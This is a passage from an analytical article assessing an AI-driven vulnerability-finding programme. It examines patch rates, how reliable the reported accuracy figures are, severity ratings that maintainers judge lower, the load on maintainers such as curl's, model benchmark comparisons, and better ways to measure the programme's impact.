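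The denominator changes the result even more. Dividing Garrity's 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates gives 0.6%, but most of those candidates never reached a maintainer, and some are not real flaws. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, maintainers had patched at least 629, or 12%. That is still low, but it is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping. The 0.6% figure better reflects how many more suspected flaws Anthropic can find than everyone can deal with.

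Anthropic's accuracy is also less certain than its headline rate suggests. By November, outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the candidate bugs they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about one in six. An earlier rate of 90.8% had the same problem. The supply-chain security company Echo warned, in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most promising ones for review first, a much smaller share of the rest could be real.

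Garrity also doubts the 94.2% because the ledger contains so many duplicates (1,654 by November) and 419 withdrawn entries. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly resolves this by explaining that the company counts a reviewed finding as a true positive if the flaw is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. A high rate is therefore compatible with many duplicates, but it is a weaker guide to how many new, useful reports the scanning produces.

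Maintainers often judge the flaws to be less serious than Claude does. Among the September entries that both rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers classed 51.3% that way. If members relied on Claude's ratings, their counts of serious flaws could also be too high.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, had a worse experience than average. By 6 November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had examined 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Curl may contain fewer serious flaws than most projects because its maintainer is unusually experienced. Still, false alarms take up volunteers' time. If each of the 19 took two hours to dismiss, together they used up most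 of a working week.

By November Anthropic had sent 63% of its reports directly to maintainers. This reduces the outside firms' workload, and some maintainers asked for it, but it moves the bottleneck to the maintainers, who also have to write the patches. Waiting for outside review is also risky. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had probably found those flaws first, and an attacker could just as easily be the next to find one.

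### How much would members have found anyway?

Counts of flaws do not show how much membership contributed, because members would have found some of the flaws with other tools. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Mozilla, which found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is stronger evidence than a simple total because the organisation and the product were the same. But Mozilla may also have spent more on the second search, looked at different code or become better at using AI, so it is hard to credit the whole increase to the model.

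Anthropic has since compared nine models on the same 21 known bugs, giving each model the source code without saying what was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The newer models' training data may have included descriptions of some of these bugs. On the nine bugs that no model recognised when asked about them directly, these three models found zero, one and five. The newest model still did best, but nine bugs is a very small sample.

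This supports Anthropic's claim that its models have improved, but it doesn't compare members with non-members. Organisations outside the programme can use public models to look for flaws in their own code. By 22 May, customers of Claude Security had used one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Schneier goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The benchmark is evidence against his claim for older Claude models, but it doesn't settle how Mythos compares with its competitors.

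Public records of flaws can't separate these effects either. Epoch AI studied a spike in severe flaws disclosed by 21 large technology companies and open-source projects. It thinks some of the increase, but not necessarily all of it, almost certainly came from flaws becoming easier to find. Its data also excludes undisclosed flaws. A rise in published flaws could mean that software is getting safer because more people are repairing it, or that attackers have more flaws to exploit.

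A useful comparison would need similar organisations that joined at different times. If a developer has 100 qualified hospitals and can admit only 50 this quarter, it could choose those 50 at random and compare their security with that of the others until the next intake. Random selection would make the comparison fair, because the hospitals that waited would be no less careful than those admitted. When a member repairs software that the waiting hospitals also use, however, both groups become safer and the difference between them shrinks, so the comparison would miss that benefit.

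Developers could start by reporting how long flaws take to fix. Anthropic wrote in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, yet maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only patched flaws, it leaves out the slowest cases. For example, if maintainers fix 12 of 100 flaws in two weeks each and leave the other 88 open for three months, the average is still two weeks. Instead of an average, developers should report the share of flaws patched within 30 and 90 days, and then the share of users who have installed the patch.

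Prevented attacks are much harder to count, since a successful defence often leaves nothing to see. In one example from Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but a cheaper public model might have done the same. By November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two. Users may have installed the patches in time, or attackers may have had little interest in the rest. Comparing the number of successful attacks on members and on similar applicants still waiting would be more informative, though serious attacks are rare enough that a developer might need several years of data.

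Leaks per member would show whether a programme is growing too fast. The rate is best measured per member-year, with 200 members taking part for six months counting as 100 member-years. Seeing no leaks over that period would prove little, because there would be about a 5% chance of that even if the true rate were 3% a year. The figure would also depend on members admitting their mistakes, which they have reasons to avoid. Developers should publish breaches at their own suppliers separately, because a rate that covers only members would leave out the supplier breach that began on 7 April.
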